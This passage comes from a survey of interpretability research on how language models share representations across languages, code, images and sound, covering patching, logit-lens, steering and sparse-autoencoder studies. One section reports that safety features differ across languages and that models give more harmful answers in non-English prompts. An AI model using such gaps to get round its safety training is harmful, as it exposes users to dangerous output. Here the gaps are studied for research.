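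The researchers estimated how much each attention head raises the probability of the correct translation when the prompt contains the matching source sentence rather than a different one. They did this for all 56 translation directions between eight languages. The most influential heads in Llama were in layers 13 and 14 (41–44% of the depth). Several ranked among the top 20 in every direction, and a head that helped in one direction almost always helped in the others.

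They then disabled the ten most helpful heads for each target language by replacing their outputs with an average. BLEU fell about twice as much as when they disabled random heads in the same layers. The model also became worse at telling right from wrong answers on GlobalMMLU, again by more than with random heads. But on MultiBLiMP, the effect was no larger than chance would explain. The model's preference for the grammatical sentence fell by 0.092 in Llama, against 0.069 with random heads, and in Aya the random heads did more damage. So translation and question answering share components, but there is little sign that judging grammar depends on these heads.

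Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, found a similar division of labour in whole-sentence translation. They gave models prompts in which the example translations were either in a mixture of languages or in the right language but unrelated to the source sentences. They then patched in attention heads' outputs from intact prompts to find the heads that repaired each kind of damage.

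In Gemma-3-12B, the heads for language and the heads for meaning were mostly different. The top 5% of each had an overlap of 0.13, though random sets of that size would overlap by only about 0.03. Adding the average outputs of about 1% of each group made the model translate nearly as well without instructions or examples as it did with instructions. The vectors from the meaning heads could come from a different language pair with little loss, except for languages the model handles badly, such as Wolof. These vectors are averages over many sentences, so they don't carry the meaning of any one sentence. The operation of preserving meaning transfers across language pairs, which is evidence for common components rather than for similar concept representations.

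Brinton and colleagues' last test was to improve a model's translation without showing it any translations. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 million tokens of text, 80% of it in Xhosa, a South African language that the model knew poorly, and the rest in English, French and German. For comparison, they trained another copy on Xhosa sentences paired with their English translations. The table shows BLEU for both models in the experiment:

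| Model and direction | Before training | Unpaired text | Paired translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Xhosa to English | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| TinyAya-3B, Xhosa to English | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English to Xhosa | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 |
| TinyAya-3B, English to Xhosa | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 |

For Xhosa to English, unpaired text brought 99% of the improvement in Llama and 73% in TinyAya, as we would expect if the models only had to learn to map Xhosa into an existing concept space. From English to Xhosa, Llama gained less than half as much from unpaired text as from translations, and all the scores remained very low. German and Thai, which Llama already translated well, showed no consistent improvement with either kind of text. The experiment also does not show how the concept space arose, because both models had already finished their main training, which may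 have included many translations.

### Word order before language

Translation often requires changing the word order as well. For example, "green car" becomes "voiture verte" in French, with the adjective after the noun. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) extends the patching method to test whether models determine word order separately from the language.

In one example, the target prompt asks for a French translation of "I saw the green car" and breaks off after "J'ai vu la", so the next word should be "voiture". The source prompt asks for a Dutch translation of "I saw the red chair" and breaks off after "Ik zag de", so the next word should be "rode" ("red"). The prompts differ in word order, language and concepts, which makes eight answers possible. When the researchers copied hidden states from the Dutch prompt into the French one, Llama 3 8B gave four of them in turn:

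| Patched layer | Share of depth | Next word | What came from the Dutch prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 14 | under 44% | voiture (French, "car") | nothing |
| from 14 | 44% | verte (French, "green") | word order |
| from 17 | 53% | groene (Dutch, "green") | word order and language |
| from 19 | 59% | rode (Dutch, "red") | everything |

The paper's experiments covered three models (Llama 3, Aya Expanse 8B and the smaller mGPT) and three kinds of phrase, including sentences with the verb before or after the object. In eight of the nine combinations of model and phrase type, word order switched at the earliest layer on average, followed by language and then concept. In the ninth, which used Llama 3, word order and language switched at the same layer.

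The separate word-order stage shows up only weakly, however. Patching raised the average probability of answers like "verte" by at most 0.10, and by almost nothing in mGPT, compared with up to 0.65 for answers like "rode". Llama 3 also showed no separate stage on a small set of 27 natural sentences. Because the experiment measures only the next word, the model could produce "verte" from a signal that an adjective comes next, without having planned the rest of the sentence.

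Logit lens results were similar. When Llama 3 translated "the red apple" from German into French, its middle layers favoured the English word "apple" over "red", matching the French order "pomme rouge". If the model translated into English first and then into French, those layers should favour "red", because English puts the adjective first. This is further evidence that the English words in the middle layers are not an intermediate English translation of the sentence.

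In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, a single attention head had most of the influence on word order. The researchers replaced its output with the head's average output for another language. If that language had the same word order, little changed. If it had a different order, the predictions moved slightly towards that order, but not towards the language itself. Yet the head's average outputs were no more similar for languages with the same word order than for others, so comparing them would not have revealed that the languages share this head.

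### What a working transplant proves

A transplanted hidden state can produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) constructed examples in which a patch activates a pathway that ordinary inputs don't, yet the output still matches the researchers' hypothesis. They also examined three common ways of changing hidden states in real models, and all three produced states outside the model's usual range. This can be harmless, for instance if the states are unusual only in directions that don't affect the later layers.

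The five-language average is open to this objection because no real prompt produces a state that mixes German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The later layers can clearly decode the concept from what the five states have in common, but they might still rely on something specific to French when they translate "citron" in an ordinary prompt.

Another well-known objection applies less strongly here. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an illusion that can arise when researchers patch only one direction of a hidden state. That direction may combine a part that varies between prompts but does not affect the output with a part that could affect the output but normally stays constant. Patching this direction then pushes the second part to a value it would not normally take, which changes the output through a dormant pathway.

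Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that other researchers dispute this interpretation, but give another reason to distrust learned patches. Training that rewards a larger change in the output can find a direction with more effect than the entire hidden state. In one published experiment on sentiment, a single learned direction scored 109.8%, compared with 100% for the whole state. Dumas and colleagues copied whole states and trained nothing, so their results can't be inflated in this way. However, a whole state also carries everything else about the prompt, so the patch doesn't show which part of the state is the concept.

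Patches can also be incomplete. When Körner and colleagues took the source state from a prompt with the same language pair as the target prompt, the model should have translated the new word as well as usual. It often did worse, especially in languages with less training data, which suggests that traces of the original word survived elsewhere in the prompt. Qian and Scherrer also point out that patching shows what information is available at a position, not where the model computed it. "Layer 16" in Llama-2-7B is therefore where the concept reaches the quotation mark, but the model may have computed it several layers earlier, at the word itself.

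*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a convincing case must show that patching a component restores a behaviour, that removing it destroys the behaviour, and that both results hold on new examples. Dumas and colleagues did the patching, and Körner and colleagues provided the new examples. Brinton and colleagues and Lasnier and colleagues removed components, but these were attention heads in other models. A more direct test would remove only what a concept's hidden states share across languages and check whether the model can still translate the word.

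## The semantic hub across languages, code, images and sound

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model's middle layers place inputs close together if they mean the same thing, such as a sum in digits and in words, or a photograph and its caption. They call this shared space a semantic hub. The proposal is broader than translation prompts can test, because those prompts can only show that languages have concepts in common, and every language reaches the model as text.

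### From the brain to language models

The name "semantic hub" comes from the hub-and-spoke model in neuroscience, in which "spoke" regions of the brain process sights, sounds and other kinds of information, and a hub in the anterior temporal lobe combines them into a single representation of, say, a dog. The model grew out of research on semantic dementia, in which this part of the brain wastes away. Patients have trouble with meaning in every modality (*A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition*, 2026). Neuroscientists still debate whether the brain has a single hub, and the analogy isn't evidence about language models either way.

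The hypothesis makes two predictions. One is that matched inputs lie closer together than unmatched ones. Let $x$ be an input of one type, $y$ its match in another type, and $u$ an unrelated input of the same type as $y$. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the hidden state for $x$ at a middle layer $\ell$, then

$$\cos(h_\ell(x), h_\ell(y)) > \cos(h_\ell(x), h_\ell(u))$$

A cosine similarity between vectors with thousands of dimensions is hard to interpret alone, so Wu and colleagues subtracted the average similarity of unmatched pairs from that of matched pairs.

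The other prediction is that the hub is readable in the model's dominant language, usually English. At a middle layer, the logit lens should give the English word for what comes next, $t_{\text{en}}$, a higher probability than the next token in the input's own language or notation, $t_{\text{in}}$:

$$p_\ell(t_{\text{en}}) > p_\ell(t_{\text{in}})$$

Closeness is a claim about similar representations, and readability in English is a claim about English alignment.

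### Sentences, sums and programs

Wu and colleagues compared the last-token hidden states of 5,260 English sentences with those of their professional Chinese translations. They tested Llama-2, Llama-3, the mainly Chinese Baichuan-2 and the multilingual BLOOM, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In all four models, the hidden states of translations were more similar than those of unmatched sentences, and the gap was widest in the middle layers.

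When Llama-3 processed 1,000 Chinese passages from Wikipedia, the lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word from layer 17 to layer 31 (53–97% of the depth). In Baichuan-2, the middle layers were closer to Chinese when the input was English. In BLOOM, whose training text was more balanced across languages, no language clearly dominated, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. Translations still had similar hidden states in BLOOM, so this similarity doesn't require a dominant language.

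"5+3" and "five plus three" could have similar representations only because "5" and "five" do. The researchers therefore also compared expressions that have the same value but no number in common, such as "5+3" and "two plus six". These 13,293 pairs were less similar than exact translations but more similar than pairs with different values, even though neither expression states its result.

In arithmetic, English never had the clear lead that it had over Chinese. When the model had to complete an equation such as "8=5+", the lens gave "three" and "3" similar probabilities until about layer 25 (78% of the depth), after which the digit became more probable.

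Word overlap is also a problem when comparing a sentence with its logical notation, since both contain the same names. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", Wu and colleagues made a false match by swapping the two names in the notation, so that Evelyn became the seller. In most of the models, the sentence was still closer to the correct notation than to the swapped one, though BLOOM did little better than chance.

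One of the clearest lens readings comes from a Python program that uses two nested loops to compare each number in a list with the others. Llama-2 was given the program up to "enumerate(numbers" in the second loop. Python requires a closing bracket next, and in the full program the following line skips the case where both loops have reached the same number. In the middle layers, the top token was "except", as though the code were an English sentence that continued "for each number except this one". "Except" is also a Python keyword, but it would be an error here.

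Larger samples support this example. At 6,923 commas inside Python lists, Llama-2's middle layers were closer to "and" than to the next item in the list, and "or" and "not" scored lower than "and". The researchers also examined 540 values passed to functions, such as the start and end values given to Python's "range". Before such a value, the early and middle layers were closer to its role, such as "start", than to the value in the code, such as 0. Only the last layers were closer to the value. These results don't test whether code and equivalent English text have similar representations, because the researchers had no set of programs with exact English equivalents.

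### Images and sounds

LLaVA-7B divides an image into patches and processes each patch as a token. Wu and colleagues gave it 1,000 photographs and their captions, and found that matching pairs were more similar than unmatched ones. The same was true of Chameleon-7B, a Meta model for images and text. For plain red, green, blue and black images, the token nearest to a patch in LLaVA's middle layers was the correct colour word up to about 20% of the time. This is far above chance for a whole vocabulary, but most patches were nearest to a different token.

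The sound experiments used SALMONN, a model that answers questions about audio, and 1,000 ten-second clips with labels such as "duck quacking". The clips' representations in the middle layers were closer to those of their own labels than to those of other labels, and the lens gave the words of the correct label a higher probability than those of an unrelated one.

A word the lens shows might come from the question rather than the sound. In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in Alibaba's 48-layer Qwen3-Omni by changing the recording while keeping the question and its four possible answers the same. They read the hidden states at the audio positions, which come before the question, and picked whichever of the four answers ranked highest in the layers between 35% and 80% of the model's depth. This answer was correct 40.0% of the time with the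 real recording, 32.2% with a different recording of the same kind and 21.8% with silence, compared with 25% for guessing.

One of the clips contains the sound of a rolling skateboard. At a single audio position, the lens first showed the Chinese word for "rolling", then "skate" and "skateboard". The Chinese word for "skiing" appeared later but never ranked first, and then disappeared. In a larger set of clips, 52.6% of the top-ranked words were English and 38.5% were Chinese, although the clips and questions were in English. A model's middle-layer representations can therefore be close to words in more than one language. The lens showed the relevant concept at only 4–30% of a clip's audio positions.

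In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing whole vectors is the wrong test. They studied three audio models on animal sounds, emotions, speakers' gender and spoken languages. For each label, they found the feed-forward neurons that responded more to it than to the other labels, once using audio and once using text. For "angry", they used recordings of angry voices and sentences such as "The speaker feels angry". They then counted the neurons found in both cases.

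When Lin and colleagues measured cosine similarity for emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni, whether the labels matched explained only 0.88% of the variation between pairs. When they measured the overlap between neuron lists instead, it explained 25%. Overlap did better than cosine similarity in all 12 combinations of model and task. This suggests that the match depends on only a small part of the vector. It doesn't overturn the SALMONN result, because Wu and colleagues had already subtracted the similarity of unmatched pairs, and Lin and colleagues measured feed-forward activity rather than the residual stream.

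### Changing the output through English words

To test whether the later layers use what matched inputs have in common, Wu and colleagues took directions from English words, used them to change the hidden states for other kinds of input, and checked the output. The table gives the best results over the strengths or layers they tried:

| Input | Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 846 additions | Llama-2 and Llama-3 | towards the next lower number word | over 90% gave the lower number and then corrected the sum |
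| 159 calls to "range" with only an end | Llama-2 | towards "start", away from "end" | 67% gained a start value |
| 48 cases with two-colour images | Chameleon | one colour replaced by a third | over 80% named both colours as intended |
| 1,000 animal sounds | SALMONN | from a mammal's name to a non-mammal's, or the reverse | the answer to "Is this animal a mammal?" shifted as intended |

The model normally completes "4=1+" with "3". When the researchers added the difference between the hidden states for "two" and "three", it wrote "4=1+2+1". The model changed the rest of the equation to keep the sum correct, rather than just replacing one digit with another.

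The researchers used images with two colours to rule out the possibility that the English word merely made the model more likely to say that colour. That could have affected the answer for both halves of the image, so an answer counted as correct only if the model named both the new colour and the one the researchers had left unchanged. The mammal question has a similar purpose, since the answer is "yes" or "no" rather than the name of the animal.

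Steering across languages had a smaller effect. The researchers used the difference between the hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" to change the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text. When they steered Llama-2's Spanish text in the negative direction, the English words lowered the average sentiment score from 0.144 to 0.097, while the Spanish words "Bueno" and "Malo" lowered it only to 0.143. English also worked better in the steering experiments of Schut and colleagues, but the standard deviation between runs here was as high as 0.024.

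These experiments add evidence that the later layers respond to the same direction whether the input is English, a sum or an image. That supports the claim that different inputs share components, at least for simple concepts such as colours and small numbers. The evidence about the middle layers is weaker than the name "hub" suggests, because the arithmetic experiments intervened at 78% of the depth in Llama-3 and 94% in Llama-2, close to the output. Steering also can't show that the model needs the shared direction when it runs without intervention.

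Lin and colleagues tested this by switching neurons off. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy on emotions began to fall once they had disabled 1,618 of the neurons that responded to emotions in both audio and text, but accuracy on the other tasks did not fall until they had disabled 71,812. The intended task failed first in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. They also steered the shared neurons with directions calculated only from text. This significantly increased target answers for 42 of 72 labels, compared with steering random neurons. In the most extreme case, Qwen2.5-Omni described 100% of silent recordings as "happy", up from 20% without steering.

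Fan and colleagues found that sound affects Qwen3-Omni's answers well before the last layers. They took ten clips, each with a question the model could answer only with the audio, then removed the audio and copied in hidden states from the run that included it. This restored nine of the ten answers when they copied the states into the layers between 35% and 80% of the model's depth, but none when they copied them into the last fifth.

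### Reasoning in prose, mathematics and code

In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) looked for a shared space for reasoning rather than for objects or words. They wrote 324 short texts covering 18 concepts, such as set intersection and cause and effect, in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. They tested five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The format of a text had much more influence on the hidden states than its concept did. Their similarity had a correlation of 0.43–0.53 with format and 0.10–0.20 with concept. Even so, a classifier trained to recognise the concepts in one format identified them in another 33–60% of the time, compared with 5.6% by chance. The concepts were easiest to detect in the middle layers.

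To isolate the shared part, Yuan and Su averaged the hidden states for each concept over all six formats, then found the ten directions along which the 18 averages differed most. If the rows of $B$ are these directions, they patched a text in one format with the same concept from another like this:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{target}} + B^\top B\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})$$

Yuan and Su replaced the hidden state only along the ten directions. Of the model's ten most probable next tokens, 90–96% stayed the same, compared with 44–56% when they replaced the whole hidden state. They conclude that the ten directions are enough for reasoning across formats.

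The control experiment undermines this conclusion. Replacing ten random directions left about 99% of the top tokens unchanged, so a high score can mean the patch did very little. Removing the ten directions did change the output, but by less than removing five directions that represent format. A more convincing test would patch in a different concept and check whether the model's conclusion changes to match, as Dumas and colleagues did with "lemon" and "book".

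Whole-state patches preserved 65–73% of the top tokens from English into mathematics, but only 16–22% from English into Python. Yuan and Su attribute this to the difference between describing a conclusion and giving a procedure for reaching it. The gap may also arise because the English and Python texts don't match as closely as two translations do. In one example, the English version states that it is raining and that the ground is therefore wet, while the Python version defines a function that returns one value if another is true. Patches from English into Chinese also preserved only 27–50%, well below the range for mathematics, which is hard to explain if the score measures shared meaning alone.

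### What the adapter contributes

LLaVA and SALMONN started as language models trained on text. Their developers attached an image or audio encoder and trained an adapter, a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can process in place of word tokens. The adapter learns to produce vectors that lead to the right caption or answer, and vectors close to the right words would do this well. The closeness Wu and colleagues measured might therefore come from the adapter's training, not from a general tendency of models to form a hub. In addition, LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, which had already learned to match images with text.

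Wu and colleagues point out that LLaVA's training doesn't directly reward similarity between images and captions. Their results for Chameleon are a better answer to the objection, because Meta trained Chameleon on images and text together instead of adding an adapter to a finished language model. Chameleon's images were also closer to their own captions, and steering with English colour words worked. The evidence for readability was less convincing, because when the researchers compared patches of photographs with the names of the objects in them, the correct name had an advantage over a random one in only one middle layer, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

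Other researchers have trained only the adapter and kept the language model frozen, so any space the model uses for images must already have existed for text. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected CLIP to Gemma-2-2B in this way. They tried to reconstruct the hidden states of image patches with sparse autoencoders trained on text. The reconstructions were poor until around layer 18 of 26 (69% of the depth), where the active features also began to match what was in the image. This suggests that the language model's own layers do much of the conversion, and that the adapter doesn't simply output words.

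Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found this pattern in Gemma but not in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, image patches came to resemble text in this way only when the researchers trained the adapter to produce states that the text autoencoders could reconstruct.

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about the early layers. They compared image patches with the hidden states of words in nearly three million image captions, rather than with single tokens. Across 15 models, this gave a fitting description for 68% of patches, compared with 24% for the logit lens. In the models they trained themselves, with the language model frozen, most patches had a fitting description from the earliest layers onwards, even when the image encoder was DINOv2, which had never been trained on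 text. The closest matches for patches in the early layers were usually hidden states from the middle layers, roughly layers 8 to 16.

This may also explain the poor early reconstructions in Gemma. If the adapter produces vectors that resemble text states from the middle layers, an autoencoder trained on the first few layers would reconstruct them badly. The objection would then be partly right, because the adapter does place images near the matching text. But it places them in a space the language model had already developed from text alone, and a small network is enough to map images into it.

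Training the language model further on the new modality may strengthen the connection. In the steering experiment by Lin and colleagues, steering shared neurons worked better than steering random ones for 18 and 17 of 24 labels in the two models whose language model had also been trained on audio, but for only seven in DeSTA2.5-Audio, whose language model was frozen. DeSTA2.5-Audio also receives a written transcript of any speech and uses a different language model, so freezing may not be the cause of the difference.

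### Text and image models trained separately

Comparing two models that have never been connected avoids the adapter. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) did this with photographs and their captions, giving the captions to DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, and the photographs to DINOv2.

Vectors from two separate models have no common coordinates, so we can't calculate a cosine similarity between them. The researchers compared neighbours instead. For each caption $i$, they found the caption whose representation was nearest in DeepSeek-V3, then ranked all the other photographs by their distance from photograph $i$ in DINOv2. If $r_i$ is the rank of the photograph that belongs to the nearest caption, and there are $N$ pairs, the Information Imbalance is

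$$\Delta = \frac{2}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

A value near 0 means that neighbours in one model are also neighbours in the other, and a value of 1 means that knowing the neighbours in one model doesn't help predict those in the other. With 1,001 pairs, a score of 0.10 would correspond to an average rank of 50, compared with about 500 by chance.

The score from DeepSeek-V3 to DINOv2 was about 0.10, better than the score of about 0.25 between CLIP's text and image encoders, which were trained together. In the opposite direction, the score was about 0.30, so the separately trained pair has no clear advantage over CLIP there. The score also depended on the image model. From DeepSeek-V3 to image-gpt-large, which learned to predict pixels, it was about 0.40.

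The best layers weren't always in the middle. DINOv2 matched the captions best at its last layer, and image-gpt-large at about 40% of its depth. Each model also represented different images of the same kind of object most similarly at roughly these layers.

Acevedo and colleagues also compared translations within DeepSeek-V3. English and Italian sentences predicted each other best around the middle of the model, where neither language was the better predictor. In the last quarter of the model, English predicted Italian better than the reverse. This pattern fits a shared representation of meaning better than an English-based one. Averaging over many tokens gave much better results than using the last token alone, so Wu and colleagues may have underestimated the similarity between translations by comparing only last tokens.

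The results for separate models help explain why a small adapter is enough. If captions and photographs already have similar neighbours, the adapter mostly has to convert one set of coordinates into another. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) goes further, arguing from 58 models that image and other models converge towards the structure of language as they improve. These findings are evidence that representations are similar, but they don't show that the same components produce them.

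## Grammar and safety features in the dictionaries of open models

Measuring how close two hidden states are does not show which parts they have in common. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can test whether a specific feature is shared, such as whether the one that responds to plural nouns in French also responds to them in Turkish. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to grammar in two open models. Grammar is a hard test because languages make different distinctions. For example, Turkish has no grammatical gender, and Finnish has many more cases than German.

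### Finding features for number, gender and tense

Brinkmann and colleagues trained one SAE each for Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was trained on 23 languages. They trained each SAE on the residual stream after layer 16, halfway through the model, using 250 million tokens from the Pile, a mostly English collection of text. Each SAE had eight times as many features as the model's hidden state has dimensions.

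To find the features that carry grammatical information, they took sentences in Aya's 23 languages from Universal Dependencies, a collection in which words have labels for properties such as number, gender and tense. For each combination of language and property, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that adds up the hidden states of a sentence's tokens and predicts the property from the total. If the probe has weights $w$, and feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and total activity $F_i$ over the sentence, the feature adds this amount to the probe's score:

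$$F_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

A feature is therefore influential if it is very active and its direction aligns with the probe's weights. The researchers measured influence with attribution patching, which multiplies the change in a feature's activity by the slope of the score. This is usually an approximation, but it should be exact here because a linear probe's slope is constant.

A few features had most of the influence on each probe. The researchers kept the 32 most influential features for each language and property, then compared the lists. Between languages, up to 50% of the distinct features on two lists were on both, or about 21 of the 32 on each list. Two random lists from Llama's roughly 33,000 features would rarely share one. This baseline is too easy to beat, though, because some features are active on almost any text.

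Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. Most features were influential in only a few languages, but most grammatical properties had several that were influential in nearly all of them. Overlap between languages was higher for properties that many languages have, such as number. With a few exceptions, overlap was about the same in Llama as in Aya, so a model doesn't need training text balanced across languages to develop shared grammatical features.

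The lists for different properties overlapped much less, by 13.9% on average. Singular and masculine were an exception at 40.6%, which makes sense because many words, such as French "il" ("he"), express both.

### Removing the shared features and switching them on

Brinkmann and colleagues then removed features and retested the probes. Removing every feature on the lists of at least two languages lowered the probes' performance in Llama to 61% on average, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%.

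This evidence is weaker than it seems. The ranking that selected the top quarter was partly based on how strongly each feature affected the probes, so removing those features was bound to do a lot of damage. The experiment also shows only what the probes rely on, and the researchers noticed that some features with a strong effect on a probe had little effect on the text the model generated.

Their translation experiment tested the model's own output. It covered English, French, German and, for number and tense, Turkish. For each property, the researchers picked one shared feature whose activity was easy to interpret, such as a feature that responds to plural nouns in several languages. While Llama translated a sentence, they set this feature to a fixed value $c$, a multiple of the highest activity they had seen in ordinary text. If $f_j(h)$ is the feature's normal activity and $d_j$ its direction,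 the new hidden state is

$$h' = h + (c - f_j(h))\,d_j$$

The rest of the hidden state stays the same, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the sentence is about one doctor and the intervention works, a French translation will have "les docteurs sont" instead of "le docteur est", and a German one will have "sind" instead of "ist". The added direction is the same in both cases, and the later layers have to turn it into the right French or German forms.

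The researchers tried 64 sentences per setting and used the probes to check whether the targeted property had changed in the finished translation. Switching on one feature was often enough to change it, though for some properties this often failed. Untargeted properties rarely changed. This supports the claim that languages share components. However, the researchers had to adjust the intervention's strength for each property and language, and some interventions produced nonsense.

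Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, reached a similar conclusion without a dictionary. To find which attention heads help produce the right verb ending, they asked six models to conjugate verbs in 29 languages and patched one head at a time from a prompt with one pronoun into a prompt with another. The models used more similar sets of heads for the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject than for the four whose verbs don't. English was in between, and its third-person singular, as in "she walks", was closer to the first group than its unchanging forms were. This would be surprising if the shared mechanism were essentially English, since most English verb forms don't change with the subject.

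### Safety features in eight languages

Number and tense have fairly clear equivalents in many languages. It is less obvious that a model should use the same features in different languages to decide whether to answer a dangerous question. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, tested this in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They machine-translated 7,745 potentially harmful questions about technology from English into Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi.

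Three other language models classified each answer as harmful or not. For every layer and language, Upadhyaya and Sikdar used an SAE to find the five features at the end of the question that best predicted a harmful answer ("harm features") and the five that best predicted a harmless answer or a refusal ("harmless features"). They calculated how much these features overlapped between each pair of languages and averaged the overlap within the early, middle and late thirds of the model.

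In the early layers, the overlap was at most 0.096 for any pair in any model. Two lists of five that share one feature have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.111, so these pairs shared less than one feature per layer on average. No early feature predicted the answer much better than chance, so the top five were probably close to arbitrary and would seldom match. The low overlap therefore doesn't show that the languages have separate safety features at that depth.

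Overlap rose in the middle layers. For German and Chinese, Gemma's harmless features had an overlap of 0.429, equivalent to sharing three of five features. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also compared the features' directions by taking the cosine between each feature on one list and the closest feature on the other. The average for German and Chinese was 0.616. Three identical features out of five would give 0.6 on their own, so the remaining features were probably not very similar.

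The features predicted the answer best in the late layers. Both kinds of signal peaked in the last third of the model in all eight languages for Gemma and Qwen, and in five for Llama. Gemma's harmless signal peaked at layer 38 of 42 for German and layer 33 for Chinese, well after the middle layers, where the two languages' harmless features overlapped most. One possible explanation is that the middle-layer features represent the question's topic, which is the same in every translation, and later layers determine the answer.

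Qwen doesn't fit this pattern, because its overlap was highest in the late layers, where the safety signal is also strongest. English had the lowest late-layer overlap in all three models:

| Model | Example of high overlap in the late layers | Highest overlap with English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.144 (Hindi–Indonesian, harmless) | 0.033 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.299 (Indonesian–Chinese, harm) | 0.042 |
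| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.598 (Indonesian–Vietnamese, harmless) | 0.125 |

Llama's 0.033 would result if English shared one feature with another language in three of the ten late layers and none in the other seven. The similarity of directions was also low, at most 0.091 in Llama, 0.101 in Gemma and 0.248 in Qwen, which suggests that English doesn't have its own copies of the other languages' features with nearly the same directions.

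### What low overlap means for safety training in English

Developers who train a model mainly in English to refuse harmful requests rely on this training to carry over to other languages. The late-layer results give reason to doubt that it does, because the features that best predict how a model answers a harmful question in English mostly differ from those that best predict it in Hindi or Chinese. Training could change the English features and leave the others unchanged.

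But Upadhyaya and Sikdar didn't train any models, so they can't say whether this happens. On a second set of harmful prompts, Llama gave harmful answers to 12.2% of the prompts in English, 20.9% in Arabic, 26.5% in Vietnamese and 28.5% in Chinese. Its safety training seems to work less well in the other three languages but not to fail completely.

Other evidence suggests that safety can transfer across languages despite low overlap. Upadhyaya and Sikdar cite earlier work in which a single refusal direction, calculated from English text, worked in 14 languages. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), classifiers trained to detect toxic text from English SAE features did only moderately worse in other languages than classifiers trained in those languages. If a safety direction is the sum of many features, two languages can have similar directions even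 though their five most predictive features differ.

The features affect the answers. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar removed the five Hindi harm features at the layer where the signal peaked, harmful answers to Hindi questions fell from 27.2% to 8.2% in Llama, from 50.9% to 19.6% in Qwen and from 10.9% to 7.5% in Gemma. Some of the drop may come from incoherent answers, which the judges counted as harmless. After the removal, only 76% of Llama's answers and 79% of Qwen's were still fully fluent.

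When overlap is high, an intervention can also change the language of the output. In layer 19 of Qwen, where Vietnamese and Chinese harm features had an overlap of 0.428, the researchers removed the Vietnamese harmless features and replaced the harm features with Chinese ones. Harmful answers fell from 19.6% to 15.6%, but the share of lines written in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. When they repeated this with features whose directions had little to do with either language, the model kept writing Vietnamese, but harmful answers fell only to 17.2%. In Llama, where the overlap was zero, the first procedure barely affected the language and reduced harmful answers from 26.5% to 20.1%. Overlap therefore poorly predicts how much an intervention will improve safety.

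### The dictionary's training text

An SAE trained mostly on English could overstate how much other languages share. If it has few features specific to Hindi or Russian, the same general features will activate on both, and the two languages will look more alike than they are. English could also look isolated, because English text would activate detailed features that text in other languages does not. The SAEs for Llama and Qwen in the safety experiments were trained mainly on the Pile, which is mostly English, so this may have contributed to English's low overlap with the other languages.

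Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether their English-heavy dictionary worked in other languages by replacing Llama's hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions. They measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained, where 0% is its performance with the hidden states set to zero and 100% is its performance with them intact. The scores were 92.6% for English, 92.9% for French, 85.2% for Turkish and 81.2% for Chinese. The dictionary therefore represents all four languages fairly well, but it loses the most information the model uses for prediction in Chinese.

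Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee reliable features, though. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* makes this point in its title, and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives an example.

SAEs trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B, differing only in their random starting values, shared just 30% of their features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore treats reconstruction and the reproducibility of features as separate measures of quality. An overlap figure from a single dictionary may partly reflect which features that dictionary happened to learn.

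The proportions of languages in an SAE's training text also seem to affect how many language-specific features it learns. Andrylie and colleagues used SAEs whose training text was 74% English, with the rest in German, French, Spanish and Italian. They found fewer features specific to these five languages than to the others they tested, and suggest that balanced text would give more even results. However, all five are European languages written in the Latin alphabet, so they may have fewer specific features because they share more with each other.

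*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) isolates the effect of the text by training matching SAEs on English Wikipedia alone and on Wikipedia in 21 languages. The researchers used each dictionary to steer translations into a different language from that of the prompt. The table gives the share of outputs in the intended language and the score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, with the English-only dictionary first:

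| Model and layer | Intended language (%) | COMET |
|---|---|---|
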